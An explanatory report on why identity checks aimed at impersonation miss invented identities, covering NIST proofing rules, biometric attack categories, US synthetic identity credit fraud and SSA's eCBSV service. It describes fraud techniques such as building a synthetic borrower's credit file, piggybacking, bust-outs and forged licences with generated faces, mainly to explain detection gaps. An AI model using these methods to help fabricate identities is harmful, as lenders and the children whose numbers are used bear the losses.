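# Why identity checks built to stop impersonation miss invented identities

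## What an identity check can and cannot establish

An identity check is a procedure that a bank, website or government office uses to decide whether to treat someone as the holder of a particular identity. Examples include typing a password and holding a passport up to a phone camera. Designers built most of these checks to stop impersonation, in which someone claims another person's identity. *An Introduction to Biometric Recognition* (Jain, Ross and Prabhakar, 2004) likewise describes the purpose of personal recognition as reserving a service for its legitimate users and keeping impostors out.

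An invented identity imitates no existing person or organisation. Somebody makes up a name, registers it and from then on holds the password or the face that goes with it. Nobody else has a better claim to the name, so there is no other owner for the check to protect. Some people invent identities to steal. Lenders call a borrower fabricated out of personal data a "synthetic identity", and computer scientists speak of a Sybil attack when one operator runs many accounts that look independent. Many others, such as novelists and forum users, do it innocently. AI agents, which are AI systems that browse, buy or post with little supervision, can also register under invented names.

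The word "identity" covers four questions that are easy to run together:

1. Does this party match the identity it claims?
2. Does that identity exist anywhere outside the system?
3. Does the same party hold other identities in the system?
4. Who answers for what this identity does?

An identity check can answer one question about a user and leave the others open. For example, a forum regular may log in as "Harbourmaster" with the right password every evening for ten years, even though no civil register lists a Harbourmaster, the same person runs three other accounts, and nobody could find that person if a post turned out to be libellous.

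### Enrolment and identity proofing

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a detailed account of how these checks fit together, written for federal agencies but open for anyone to use. NIST (2025) released the fourth revision in July 2025, after almost four years of work and nearly 6,000 public comments. It covers only people, and does not explicitly address machine-to-machine authentication or software that calls an online service on a person's behalf.

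In NIST's *Digital Identity Model*, a person starts as an applicant, becomes a subscriber on enrolment, and is a claimant at each later login. At enrolment, the service opens an account and attaches something the holder can produce again: a password, a cryptographic key, or a biometric template, which is a stored measurement of a face, voice or iris. This step does not require the name on the account to be true. Under NIST's "no identity proofing" category, the service need not link the applicant to any real person, and most ordinary web accounts would fall into this category.

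Where the name does matter, the service adds identity proofing. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) defines this as establishing, with some degree of assurance, a relationship between the party at the other end of the connection and a real-life person, and divides it into three steps that come before enrolment.

The service begins with *resolution*. It collects documents and personal details (name, date of birth, address, a government number such as a Social Security number) until these single out one individual among the people it serves. The next step is *validation*, in which the service examines the document for signs of forgery and compares the details with an outside source. The best source is the body that issued the record, such as a state motor vehicle department for a driving licence. Temoshok and colleagues also accept a "credible" source, which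 may be a regulated company that gathers details from several places and correlates them. A match with such a company's data is weaker evidence that the person exists, because a false entry that has spread to several databases will match across all of them.

The last step ties the applicant to the record. The applicant might return a code sent to a phone number or postal address, log in to an existing bank account, report the amount of a tiny payment, or have their face compared with the portrait on the document. Temoshok and colleagues no longer allow a service to use quiz questions about the applicant's personal history for this.

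These methods differ in what they show about an invented identity. Returning a code proves only that the applicant controls a phone, and someone who invents an identity can use their own. A face comparison proves more if the document is genuine, because some authority has already tied that face to that name. If the document is a forgery bearing the applicant's own portrait, the comparison correctly finds that the faces match. Validation therefore has to catch the invention, but its tolerances are loose. Automated document checkers meet the guideline if they wrongly pass no more than one fraudulent document in ten, while face comparison must confuse two different people no more than once in 10,000 comparisons. The first figure concerns deliberate forgeries and the second mostly concerns chance resemblance, so the second does not measure the accuracy of the whole process. Comparing the applicant's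 details with outside records has to catch the forgeries that the document checkers miss.

NIST's guidance does address invented identities. Temoshok and colleagues list synthetic identity fraud separately from identity theft, and they design even the lowest of their three levels of assurance to protect against it. That level requires only one acceptable piece of evidence. The middle level requires more evidence and a stricter check that it belongs to the applicant, and the highest requires the applicant to meet a trained agent on site and give a biometric sample. All the countermeasures they list against synthetic identities are part of proofing: collecting documents, checking details with outside sources, comparing the applicant with the evidence, and searching death records. The death search helps when the fabricator has borrowed the details of someone who died, but it can't detect a person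 who never lived, because no death record exists.

These checks also depend on the outside source being sound. *Exploring the Risks and Challenges of National Electronic Identity (NeID) System* (Edu, Hooper and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2018 software vulnerability in Aadhaar, India's national identity scheme, that allowed people to generate unauthorised identity numbers. A bank that checked such a number against the national system might well have received confirmation that it existed.

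### Uniqueness checks

Proofing establishes at best that an identity exists and that the applicant owns it. It does not show whether the applicant already has an account under another name. To check that, the service searches for the applicant's face or fingerprint among everyone already enrolled. Edu and colleagues describe the same step in national identity schemes, where the search also covers biographical details and numbers from official documents.

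Temoshok and colleagues permit this one-to-many search but don't require it. A service that uses it must keep false matches to at most one in 1,000 searches, and staff must review any match before the service rejects the applicant, because twins and lookalikes do apply to the same provider. The trade publication Biometric Update notes that the meaning of "false acceptance" depends on what the person claims. A false match at a login lets a stranger in, but when a new applicant truthfully claims not to be in the database, it gets an honest person refused. False matches also become more likely as the database grows, which is a serious problem for schemes that aim to issue one credential per person.

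Even a perfect search that finds no match shows only that this face is new to this database. Someone's first invented identity passes, and so does a second one at a different company. NIST's other control on multiple accounts is even weaker against invented identities. A provider that lets one subscriber hold several accounts must keep a map of all those that share a government number or the same core personal details. Someone who invents new details for each account will appear on that map as several unrelated people.

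### The verification rule and its hidden assumption

After enrolment a service seldom repeats the proofing. It repeats verification, a one-to-one comparison between what the claimant presents now and what somebody enrolled earlier. (NIST gives the name "verification" to the last step of proofing and calls the later comparison "authentication". In the biometrics literature the later comparison is verification, and the word has that sense below.)

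Let c be the claimed identity, t_c the template enrolled for c, and x the new sample, for example a fresh photograph of a face. A function s scores how alike the two are. The system accepts the claimant if

s(x, t_c) ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold that the operator chooses. A higher τ keeps out more strangers and turns away more rightful users. Passwords fit the same scheme, with a score of one for an exact match and zero for anything else.

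Counting this rule's errors also requires knowing the rightful owner of c, written o(c), who does not appear in the rule. Accepting a party p is correct if p is o(c) and false otherwise. The false accept rate is the share of attempts by people other than o(c) that the system accepts. However, the system holds a template from whoever enrolled, e(c), and tests only whether p resembles e(c). The published error rate therefore describes real security only if e(c) and o(c) are the same person.

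Suppose first that a thief enrols under a living woman's name. Then e(c) is the thief and o(c) is the woman. The system records a match each time the thief logs in, but each match is a false accept. The matcher cannot detect the error, but the woman can come forward and prove it with her birth certificate.

Suppose somebody makes up the name Tobias Wrenfield and opens an account under it, using their own face as the template and choosing their own password. Then o(c) is either nobody, in which case "false accept" has no meaning for this account, or the person who registered, in which case every login they make is a correct accept. For one-to-one comparison during proofing, Temoshok and colleagues allow a false match no more than once in 10,000 and a wrongful rejection no more than once in 100. If Wrenfield's inventor logs in once a day for a year, a system that just meets those limits accepts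 them about 361 times and rejects them three or four times, and only the rejections count as errors under the usual scoring.

A more accurate matcher doesn't help detect invented identities, and may make the problem worse. Lowering the false match rate to one in a million would better protect Wrenfield's account from impostors, but eliminating wrongful rejections would also ensure that the person who invented the identity always gets in. No value of the threshold τ separates an invented identity from a real one, because the score only compares the registrant with themselves.

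The rule does provide continuity, and NIST claims no more for it. According to the authentication volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), a successful login gives reasonable assurance that today's user is the one who used the service before, and the resulting identifier may be a pseudonym. Edu and colleagues make the slightly stronger claim that the person is the same one whom the system "verified and enrolled", which holds only if someone verified that person's identity.

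### Three aims of an attacker

Invented identities fit poorly into the categories biometrics researchers use for attacks. A *presentation attack* is an attempt to make a biometric system reach a wrong decision through what is shown to its sensor. The current international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), distinguishes two types of attacker: impostors, who intend to be recognised as someone else, and concealers, who intend to avoid being recognised as anyone known to the system. The superseded first edition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2016), divides impostors into those who target a specific enrolled person and those who would accept a match with any enrolled person, so both kinds need someone who is already in the system.

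*Presentation Attack Detection for Iris Recognition* (Czajka and Bowyer, 2018), a survey of attacks on systems that recognise people by their irises, describes an aim that the standard terms do not cover. An attacker may want to enrol an identity that corresponds to no real person and match it later. Czajka and Bowyer call this a hybrid, and elsewhere a more sophisticated form of concealment. The field has agreed measures of success for the other two aims: the share of impostor attempts that match the victim, and the share of concealer attempts that fail to match the attacker. The survey gives no equivalent measure for enrolling an invented identity. Czajka and Bowyer expected that the terminology might expand to cover such cases, but the 2023 edition of the standard still has only two types of attacker.

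The third aim can be forced into the existing pair only in some cases. An attacker who already has an account and presents an artificial iris to open another is avoiding recognition, which is concealment. At the next login, the same attacker wants to be recognised as a particular enrolled individual, which looks a little like imposture. Neither category fits Wrenfield's inventor, who had no earlier account, hid nothing from the camera and copied nobody. The name was false, but it never passed through the sensor. The standard's scope stops at the capture device, so it doesn't cover lies typed into a form. Buyers make a mistake when they treat a product that passes tests of this kind as protection against fake people in general.

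Liveness detection, which tries to tell a living person at the camera from a photograph, mask or recording, has the same limit. Temoshok and colleagues prescribe a test for remote proofing that measures how often *impostor* attacks get past, and they require a rate below 7%. A living person showing their own face under a made-up name is, to the detector, a genuine presentation. ISO/IEC notes that such detection "cannot infer the biometric capture subject's intent".

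Experiments on enrolling artificial irises are few and old, but they show that the third aim is practical. Czajka and Bowyer recount a 2002 demonstration in which Thalheim and colleagues enrolled a printed iris on a commercial device, which then admitted anyone who held the printout. Ruiz-Albacete and colleagues used a printed iris both to enrol and to log in, and 34% of attempts succeeded. When they enrolled a real eye and then presented a print of it, 37% did. They counted only the 72% of fake images that their software could process, and they ran the matcher at a more lenient setting than iris systems normally use, so neither figure shows how well the attacks would work on current equipment. In their tests, enrolling a fake worked about as well as copying a real person's iris, though Czajka and Bowyer remark that researchers more commonly study copying.

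### Who notices, and who answers

Impersonation usually has a victim, who can notice the fraud even when the identity check missed it. She may find a stranger's loan on her credit file, or get a letter about an account she never opened, and complain. Temoshok and colleagues build on this by requiring the service to send a notice to a validated address after every successful proofing, with instructions for anyone who wants to deny having taken part. They also require the provider to give people who think they are victims of fraud a way to report it.

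When an identity is invented, the notice goes to the person who invented it. Temoshok and colleagues seem to recognise this, since they list the notice as a defence against identity theft and against tricking people into enrolling, but not against synthetic identities. If the identity was built around a real person's number, there may still be someone who could object, but if it is a complete fabrication, there is no one. The organisation then has to discover the fraud from its own losses or from patterns across accounts. Complaint figures therefore probably understate invented identities relative to stolen ones, by an amount that cannot be worked out from the complaints alone.

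Complaints deal with harm to the owner of an identity. When someone uses an identity to harm others, the question is who can be held responsible. NIST gives the example of someone changing the rate at which a dam releases water. The operator wants a person it can question, dismiss or sue, not just a familiar login. Proofing helps by linking the account to a person, but that person can later give the credentials to someone else. NIST concedes that very few technical controls can detect or prevent this when the subscriber does it willingly. An account may therefore belong to a real, unique, thoroughly documented person who had nothing to do with how it was used.

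Conversely, someone can be answerable even though the public identity is invented. A columnist may write under a false name while the editor keeps the real one on file, and readers with a grievance know where to send it.

### Pseudonyms

Using an invented identity is not in itself fraud. Mary Ann Evans published as George Eliot. People use made-up names to ask about an illness, report on an employer, or stay out of reach of a violent former partner, which is legal in most places. NIST treats it as normal for one person to have several digital identities, and for a service to offer anonymous or pseudonymous accounts when it does not need to know who someone is in real life. It also allows a provider to open an account for an applicant who has not gone through identity proofing, as long as the account record shows that.

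Requiring every identity to be tied to a legal name harms some people who have done nothing wrong. Edu and colleagues cite women in India who had been saving money in secret. When they had to open bank accounts, husbands and relatives with power over them could discover their savings more easily. Temoshok and colleagues write that collecting more personal information than a service needs can reduce people's autonomy and trust, and leaves more data for somebody to steal.

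NIST's definition of synthetic identity fraud requires both the fabrication of a person or entity and a dishonest act for personal or financial gain. The dishonesty generally lies in letting someone rely on a false claim about identity. A lender relies on the borrower existing and repaying the loan. People who count votes or signatures rely on each one coming from a different person. Readers of a pseudonymous blog may rely only on the writer being the same as last week, so a password check is adequate for them.

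## Invented borrowers in the US credit system

The United States has no population register that lenders can use to confirm that a borrower exists. Lenders rely instead on the Social Security number, which the Social Security Administration (SSA) created in 1936 to track people's earnings and benefits, and on the credit file, a record of a person's borrowing and repayment. Companies called credit bureaus compile these files from lenders' reports and sell them to other lenders.

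The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) argues that synthetic identities are more common in the United States than elsewhere because identification there depends so heavily on personal details that rarely change, such as birth dates and Social Security numbers. Data breaches exposed more than 446 million records of personal information in 2018, and a stranger can type these details into a form as easily as their owner can.

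### From a rejected application to a good credit score

The Federal Reserve illustrates the fraud with "Sam", an invented person presented as a married 30-year-old copywriter with two children. To create him, the fraudster took a five-year-old's Social Security number from a data breach and added a made-up name and birth date, a post-office box, forged documents, and social media accounts with photographs of other people.

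Sam applies for a credit card. The bank asks a credit bureau about him, the bureau reports that he has no credit history, and the bank turns him down. But the bureau automatically opens a file for any applicant it has not seen before, even if the application fails. The next lender to ask about Sam therefore finds the file created by his rejected application, which is the first independent-looking evidence that he exists.

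The fraudster keeps applying for credit as Sam, the invented borrower, until a lender approves him, sometimes one that specialises in risky borrowers. The fraudster then spends small amounts and repays them on time for months or years, which raises Sam's credit score and limits. Some fraudsters speed this up by paying a stranger with good credit to add the invented person to an existing account, which can copy the stranger's good history onto the invented person's credit file. ID Analytics, a company that sells fraud-detection models, estimated that nearly half of synthetic identities are added to accounts this way. Eventually the fraudster borrows up to every limit and disappears, which lenders call a "bust-out".

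Once Sam, an invented borrower, has a credit history, a lender can check his file carefully and still wrongly conclude that he exists. The file accurately records that somebody using his name borrowed and repaid money. But everything in it traces back to details the fraudster supplied on the first application, so a lender who treats the file as proof that Sam is real is relying on the fraudster's claims.

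### Why the first user of a number counts as its owner

Credit bureaus and lenders generally presume that the first person to establish credit under a Social Security number is the person SSA issued it to. This is usually right, since most people who open a first account are young adults or newcomers using their own number. It is also convenient, because a bureau with no record of the number has nothing to compare the applicant with. Password and face checks similarly assume that whoever enrolled an identity is its rightful owner.

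The presumption then harms the number's real owner. When the five-year-old turns 18 and applies for a student loan, she may find Sam's unpaid debts attached to her number and have to prove that she is its genuine holder. She generally won't owe the money if she can show that she had no part in the fraud, but she may have to pay legal fees. The Federal Reserve also mentions rejected tax returns, refused disability benefits and errors in health records. *SSA to tighten up service to identity theft victims under new law* (Bracken, 2026) describes a law signed in October 2026 that requires SSA to provide one point of contact for people whose numbers have been compromised. That should make the repair less tiresome, but it doesn't help her during the 13 years before she finds out.

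Lenders used to have a crude test that might have caught Sam. Until 2011, the first three digits of a Social Security number showed where SSA had issued it, and the remaining digits followed a predictable order over time. A lender could check whether the number fit the applicant's history, and question a 30-year-old man whose number had been issued only five years earlier or in a state he had no connection with.

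SSA began assigning Social Security numbers at random on 25 June 2011, to protect their integrity and to extend the supply of nine-digit combinations. A number tied to the time and place of someone's birth is easier to guess, so the change probably gave real people some protection against impersonation. But it also removed the test for invented borrowers, because a randomly assigned number doesn't show where or when it was issued. A lender looking only at the digits has more trouble telling it from a number that SSA has never issued.

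It is hard to say how much difference randomisation made. The Federal Reserve's *Detecting Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) cites a count by the data company LexisNexis of new identities that first appeared in a credit bureau's records rather than through, for example, a birth or a driving licence. Their number grew dramatically after randomisation and rose by 800% in 2015, while the total number of new identities stayed roughly constant. That fits a rise in synthetic borrowers, although data breaches and online applications were also growing in those years. ID Analytics estimated that nearly 40% of synthetic identities used a randomised number. Most therefore used older numbers, which the geographical test still covers, so randomisation can't be the whole explanation.

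### Fabrication, manipulation and compilation

The Federal Reserve distinguishes three ways of making a synthetic identity:

- *Fabrication* uses no real person's details at all.
- *Manipulation* starts from real details and changes them slightly.
- *Compilation* combines real details with false ones, as Sam's inventor did.

Who might notice the fraud depends on the type of identity. A compiled identity often uses a real person's Social Security number, though fraudsters prefer the numbers of children, elderly people and homeless people, who seldom look at their credit reports. A manipulated identity may well be the borrower's own, with a few details changed to escape a bad credit record. Some credit-repair firms sell such borrowers nine-digit "credit privacy numbers", which may be valid Social Security numbers that SSA has not yet assigned. Law enforcement officials consider it illegal to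 use one to get credit, even if the buyer intends to repay.

According to the Federal Reserve, the Justice Department charged 18 people in 2013 over a scheme that had run for ten years across 28 states and eight countries. The ring combined unissued Social Security numbers with made-up personal details to create more than 7,000 identities, and obtained more than 25,000 credit cards in their names. It also set up 80 sham companies. Some of these sent payment information to the credit bureaus and backdated account openings, so that recently invented people looked like long-standing customers.

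The ring stole more than $200 million, or nearly $29,000 per identity. Some industry experts have guessed the true loss was close to $1 billion. Most of the defendants pleaded guilty, and prosecutors dropped the charges in a few cases. SSA had not issued these numbers to anyone, so there were no owners to check their credit reports and object. A search of SSA's records should have exposed every one of them, but the service SSA then offered lenders required written consent and usually took several days, which was slow for a credit card application.

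### Losses that look like bad debt

Most of the older models that lenders use to screen applications for fraud look for stolen identities. ID Analytics reported that such models failed to flag between 85% and 95% of the applicants it had identified as likely synthetic identities. A high miss rate is plausible because the two frauds look different. A thief who uses a real person's credit has to spend quickly, before the victim reads a statement, while a borrower with an invented identity can spend slowly and pay the bills. The exact figure is less reliable, because it dates from 2019 or earlier and comes from a company that sells an alternative and decided for itself which applicants were synthetic.

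Invented borrowers are harder to detect after a lender approves them. The credit bureau TransUnion found that, on average, lenders had charged off (stopped expecting repayment on) less than 30% of the likely synthetic accounts in a portfolio. The Federal Reserve infers that the rest were temporarily behaving like normal customers. Some may have been normal customers whom TransUnion had mislabelled, or people who had altered their own details and intended to keep paying. In any of these cases, a lender can learn very little from a good repayment record about whether the borrower exists.

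When Sam stops paying, his account looks like that of someone who has lost a job. The lender's collections staff write and call but reach nobody. To classify the loss as fraud, the lender would have to establish that Sam was invented or never meant to repay, and an investigation may cost more than it could recover. The lender therefore often writes the debt off as an ordinary credit loss. Lenders also define synthetic fraud differently, so one bank can record a case as fraud while another would record the same case as bad debt.

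If the lender had recorded the loss as fraud rather than bad debt, it could have looked for other accounts with Sam's number or address. Instead, the credit bureaus delete the missed payments after seven years, and the fraudster can start again with the same identity. Some fraudsters also claim identity theft in the invented person's name to get the lender to reverse the charges. Complaint figures may therefore omit most invented identities and include a few as victims.

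Estimates of the total loss are old and come from the industry. Auriemma Group, a consultancy, put US lenders' losses at $6 billion in 2016, up to 20% of all their credit losses, with an average of more than $15,000 written off per case. The estimate left out store cards and car loans. *Actions Needed to Help Ensure Success of Electronic Verification Service* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, mentions a later estimate of $20 billion for 2020. Definitions of the fraud vary so much that the two figures can't show how fast it grew.

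### What FinCEN means by impersonation

The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) counts synthetic identities as "impersonation", so its high figure for impersonation does not show that impersonating real people is a larger problem than inventing identities. FinCEN's *Identity-Related Suspicious Activity* analyses reports that banks and other firms sent to the agency in 2021, and classes 69% of the identity-related ones as impersonation. FinCEN uses the word for false information that gets past the step at which a firm checks whether an identity exists. Identity theft, in which a criminal uses a real person's details without permission, appears under "compromise" instead.

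| FinCEN's type of activity | FinCEN's class | Reports, 2021 | Suspicious amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| General fraud | Impersonation | 1.2 million | $149 billion |
| False records | Impersonation | about 423,000 | $45 billion |
| Identity theft | Compromise | about 222,000 | $36 billion |
| Account takeover | Compromise | about 80,000 | $9 billion |
| Synthetic identity | Impersonation | about 3,000 | $182 million |

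General fraud makes up most of the "impersonation" total, and FinCEN defines it only as deception for financial or personal gain, so nobody can separate these figures into people who copied a real identity and people who made one up. The percentages are also based on 2.4 million counts from about 1.6 million reports, because a single report can fall under several types.

The 3,000 reports of synthetic identity almost certainly undercount the cases. Some may have been reported under other categories, since FinCEN's examples of general fraud include opening card accounts with false information and running them up to the limit, as Sam's inventor did, and its examples of false records include fake Social Security numbers. A lender that wrote Sam off as bad debt may not have filed a report at all, which is why GAO considers the $182 million a likely underestimate.

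The lack of complaints from victims also contributes to the underreporting of synthetic identities, though only indirectly, since firms file these reports. FinCEN notes that firms discover identity theft in several ways, such as learning that the supposed applicant is dead or in prison, and that victims sometimes alert them. A wholly invented borrower has no victim to alert the firm. The table has 74 reports of identity theft for each report of a synthetic identity. The true ratio must be lower, but FinCEN's data don't show how much lower.

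### Checking the number against the registry

A 2018 law required the Social Security Administration (SSA) to let lenders check applicants' details electronically. SSA opened the service, called electronic Consent Based Social Security Number Verification (eCBSV), to a pilot group in June 2020 and to all eligible financial firms in February 2022. A lender sends an applicant's name, birth date and Social Security number. SSA compares them with its master file and returns a "yes" or "no" in real time, with a warning if the holder of the number has died.

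A "yes" means that SSA has a record of a person with that number, name and birth date, not that the applicant is that person. SSA's 2026 *Supporting Statement for Electronic Consent Based Social Security Number Verification (eCBSV)* states that the check "does not authenticate the identity of the number holders". SSA's user agreement forbids lenders to advertise the service as identity verification, and SSA attaches a similar disclaimer to the older, slower service.

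The consent requirement adds limited protection. The holder of a Social Security number is supposed to agree to each check, but the lender collects the signature from the applicant, and the Social Security Administration does not confirm who signed. Someone who invents a borrower using a five-year-old's number could sign in the child's place. That would be a false statement on a legal document, but the risk is unlikely to deter someone already committing a larger fraud.

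Even so, eCBSV checks whether the claimed person exists outside the credit system, which the credit file could not show. Sam fails because SSA's record for his number shows a child with another name and birth date. The 2013 ring's unissued numbers would also fail. A thief who has a living woman's complete details passes. Possession checks, such as a code sent to a phone, and comparisons of a face with a document have different strengths.

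| Applicant | Registry check (name, birth date, number) | Possession or face check |
|---|---|---|
| Thief with a real person's complete details | Passes, because every detail matches | Can catch the thief, who lacks the owner's phone and doesn't resemble the portrait on a genuine document |
| Compiled identity, such as Sam | Caught, because the number belongs to someone with other details | Usually passes, because the fraudster supplies the phone and the portrait |
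| Honest person whose name differs from SSA's record | Wrongly flagged | Passes, correctly |

The possession check works against the thief only if the lender uses a phone number or address it already knows is the owner's. The face comparison works only if the lender can recognise a forged document, including one with a computer-generated portrait.

The two kinds of check are more useful together than the table may suggest. To get a "yes" from SSA, a fraudster must use a real person's complete details, which turns the fraud back into impersonation. The lender can then compare the applicant's face with the real person's, and that person may notice an unfamiliar debt. Children's numbers also become much less useful, because the fraudster would have to give the child's actual birth date to match SSA's record, and lenders don't issue credit cards to young children.

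### Uptake and cost

SSA expected lenders to use eCBSV far more than they have. In November 2020 it forecast that 123 firms would connect directly and make 1.1 billion requests in the 2021 financial year. GAO found that by the end of the 2023 financial year, 25 firms were connected and made 76.8 million requests a year, about 7% of the forecast. The low number of requests is stronger evidence of underuse than the low number of firms, because most of the firms were intermediaries, and about 946 financial institutions used the service through them in 2023.

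Price was part of the trouble, because the law requires SSA to recover the full cost of the service from its users. By the end of 2023, SSA had spent about $62 million and collected about $25 million. It had fewer users than planned, so it raised the price. A firm making seven million checks a year would have paid $276,500 (about 4 cents a check) under the fees announced in 2019 and $4.5 million (about 64 cents a check) under those of July 2023. GAO interviewed a nonrepresentative sample of 16 firms, and several said they had responded by checking only their riskier customers or products.

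One firm told GAO that it could buy other products for validating an applicant's details, such as credit reports, at about half the price. Credit bureaus hold names, addresses and numbers from many sources, including people's own credit applications. This is probably good enough for most purposes, but it is nearly useless for checking Sam, because the bureau first learned about him from his applications. A lender that uses the cheaper products may be checking a fraudster's statements against a copy of the same statements.

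Ten of the 16 firms also complained that a "no" without an explanation was hard to use, because it could mean fraud, a typing error or a changed name. One firm limited its use of eCBSV because false mismatches could lead it to turn away legitimate customers. SSA officials replied that more informative answers might help fraudsters. The matching process tolerates some common typing errors, and someone who knew how much it tolerated could adjust false details until they passed.

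GAO recommended that SSA set goals for eCBSV, perhaps including the change in synthetic fraud that financial institutions report. SSA had said its main aim was to recover the service's cost. According to GAO, by December 2025 SSA had adopted targets for measures such as response times and the time to enrol a firm, along with goals for cost, enrolment and the number of checks. None of the measures GAO describes counts frauds prevented, so SSA could meet its targets without knowing whether eCBSV reduces synthetic fraud, as Congress intended.

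### Changes since 2025

In March 2025 SSA (2025) announced that it would cut its Social Security verification system's operating costs by up to about 40% and fees by about 25%, and provide more information when details do not match. The ABA Banking Journal's *Enhancements, cost reductions announced for Social Security verification system* (2025) reports that the agency consulted the financial industry, including a coalition founded by the American Bankers Association. SSA's *Notice of Tier Fee Decrease* (2025) lists annual fees from $5,100 for up to 10,000 checks to about $5.9 million for up to 200 million. SSA expected to recover its remaining $25.5 million during the 2027 financial year.

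Use of eCBSV was weak when its prices fell. SSA's supporting statement lists 21 participating firms and 58 million requests for the 2024 financial year, fewer than GAO had counted a year earlier. In January 2026, SSA also gave GAO a plan to open eCBSV by June of that year to organisations beyond those the 2018 law allows. Telephone companies, for example, which GAO had named as possible users, could use it to check new customers.

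The more important change is that, since 31 May 2025, SSA has told lenders which of the three details failed to match when it returns a "no", according to its *Addendum to the Supporting Statement*. This should help lenders separate Sam from an honest applicant. If only the surname differs from SSA's record, a marriage is a likely explanation. If the name and birth date both differ, the lender has a better reason to suspect a compiled identity.

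SSA attached two conditions to the extra detail. Lenders must not tell applicants which item failed, which makes it harder for a fraudster to correct false details by trial and error but also leaves honest applicants to guess what is wrong. Lenders also must not publish any analysis of the results or of SSA's matching process, so the firms best placed to measure how often eCBSV wrongly rejects people cannot publish their findings.

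### How honest details fail to match

The nearest public evidence is an audit of SSA systems other than eCBSV. *Numident Verification Systems* (2026), from SSA's Inspector General, examines the systems that match incoming reports of deaths, wages and imprisonment to SSA's master file, the Numident. Between 2021 and 2025, four of these systems failed to match about 1.3 billion of 13.9 billion transactions, or 9%.

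The auditors picked out 30 of the failures and found that all could have matched under better rules. Staff following SSA's manual policy would have matched 26. The discrepancies were mostly trivial, such as a similar-sounding first name with a different initial letter, one half of a compound surname, or a first name and surname swapped. SSA employees had known since at least July 2015 that one system could not match surnames of exactly seven letters, and the agency had not corrected this by August 2025.

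Better rules would probably fix far fewer than all of the 1.3 billion failures. The auditors chose the 30 cases by judgement, and a broader test in the same audit gave a much lower figure. At their request, SSA ran 300 unmatched wage reports through a more tolerant program, which matched seven with at least 90% confidence. Four of the seven were among ten reports that the auditors had picked by hand, so the program matched only three of the other 290, or about 1%. That program was just one of several methods they tried, and 1% may well be too low.

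It is also unclear how far any of this applies to eCBSV. SSA officials told GAO that they used the same matching logic across more than 3,500 data exchanges, but the Inspector General found that the rules differed between systems and that staff could not explain most of the differences. Errors in the records themselves do affect eCBSV, which cannot report a death to a lender until SSA has recorded it. In one case, SSA rejected a death report with the names in reverse order and then overpaid the dead person about $83,000.

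In October 2026, SSA announced that it had corrected nearly 50 million Social Security number records. Fox Business' *Social Security corrects nearly 50 million records in largest SSN cleanup* (2026) describes this as the largest such effort in the agency's history. Many of those errors may never have affected a credit application, but a mismatch that a lender blames on the applicant may come from an error in the registry.

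### Why most of the people flagged are honest

Suppose 1,000,000 people apply for credit and 0.5% of them use synthetic identities. A check catches 90% of the synthetic applicants and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has published error rates for eCBSV.

- There are 5,000 synthetic applicants, and the check catches 0.90 × 5,000 = 4,500.
- There are 995,000 honest applicants, and the check flags 0.02 × 995,000 = 19,900.

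The check flags 24,400 applicants, and only about 18% of them are synthetic. It flags more than four real people for every synthetic borrower it catches, because honest applicants are so numerous that even 2% of them far outnumber the synthetics. Catching all 5,000 synthetics would raise their share of those flagged to only 20%. To raise it to half, the lender would have to cut the false alarm rate from 2% to about 0.45%.

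These errors affect some groups more than others. A registry check tends to flag people whose names vary between records, such as those who changed their name on marriage or who have compound surnames, which are common in families from Spanish-speaking countries. In tests of credit history, a man of 40 with a six-month-old file looks suspicious, but the Federal Reserve warns that relying on the length of the file alone would penalise immigrants and people who have recently come out of poverty or prison. The Federal Reserve also lists a Social Security number issued after 2011 as a common feature of synthetic identities. An engineer who moved from Lagos to Houston last year looks a lot like Sam on paper, because she has a new number, a short credit file and perhaps a name that two clerks spelled differently.

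She will probably have the same problem at the next bank, because the error is in a registry that hundreds of lenders consult. Under SSA's conditions, the bank cannot tell her whether to correct her name or her birth date.

Lenders have a financial reason to tolerate these false rejections. If each of the 4,500 synthetics would have cost $15,000, the average that Auriemma gave for 2016, then rejecting everyone flagged saves $67.5 million, or about $3,400 for each of the 19,900 honest people rejected. A lender that expects to earn less than this from a typical new customer gains financially by rejecting everyone flagged. This rough calculation probably overstates the savings, since not every synthetic account ends in a bust-out, but it suggests that lenders' own interests will do little to protect honest applicants.

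A fairer policy would treat a mismatch as a reason to look again. The lender could ask the 24,400 people for a passport or driving licence and compare the photo with the applicant's face. Most of the honest applicants should pass, including the engineer from Lagos. The 4,500 synthetics would need forged documents, and would get through only if the lender failed to recognise the forgeries.

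## Generated faces and forged documents in remote account opening

A bank that opens accounts remotely can check an applicant's identity through the camera on their phone. The applicant photographs a passport or driving licence and then takes a selfie. Software reads the name, birth date and number on the document, looks for signs of forgery, extracts the portrait and scores how closely it resembles the selfie. A liveness test checks that a living person is at the camera.

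*Remote Identity Proofing for EUDI Wallet Onboarding*, a July 2025 paper by the French and German cybersecurity agencies (ANSSI and BSI), lists three goals for a remote identity check: to confirm that the face is live and untampered, that the document is genuine and in the applicant's possession, and that the face matches the document. Only the document goal is relevant to whether the named person exists. NIST's *Identity Proofing Overview* also requires the service to compare the applicant's details with an outside source, much as lenders do with Social Security numbers.

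### Why a perfect match can be circular

The service compares the applicant's selfie with the portrait on the document and accepts the applicant if the similarity score is at or above a set threshold. It may later apply the same rule at login. The comparison is useful because the portrait normally comes from someone other than the applicant. A motor vehicle office, for example, photographed the licence holder years ago, so the face of a thief who steals the licence doesn't match the portrait.

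Suppose the inventor of Tobias Wrenfield, the made-up account holder, would rather not use their own face. They generate the face of a man who doesn't exist, put one image of it on a forged licence and submit another as the selfie. The software correctly finds that the faces match. But the applicant supplied both images, so the match shows only that the two images show the same face.

Under the limits in NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements*, a genuine holder matches at least 99% of the time and a stranger at most once in 10,000 comparisons. A match is therefore at least 9,900 times as likely from the holder as from a random thief with the holder's licence, which makes it strong evidence against theft. The invented Wrenfield also matches about 99% of the time, so a match is no more likely if he is real than if he is invented, and it gives the bank no evidence that he exists.

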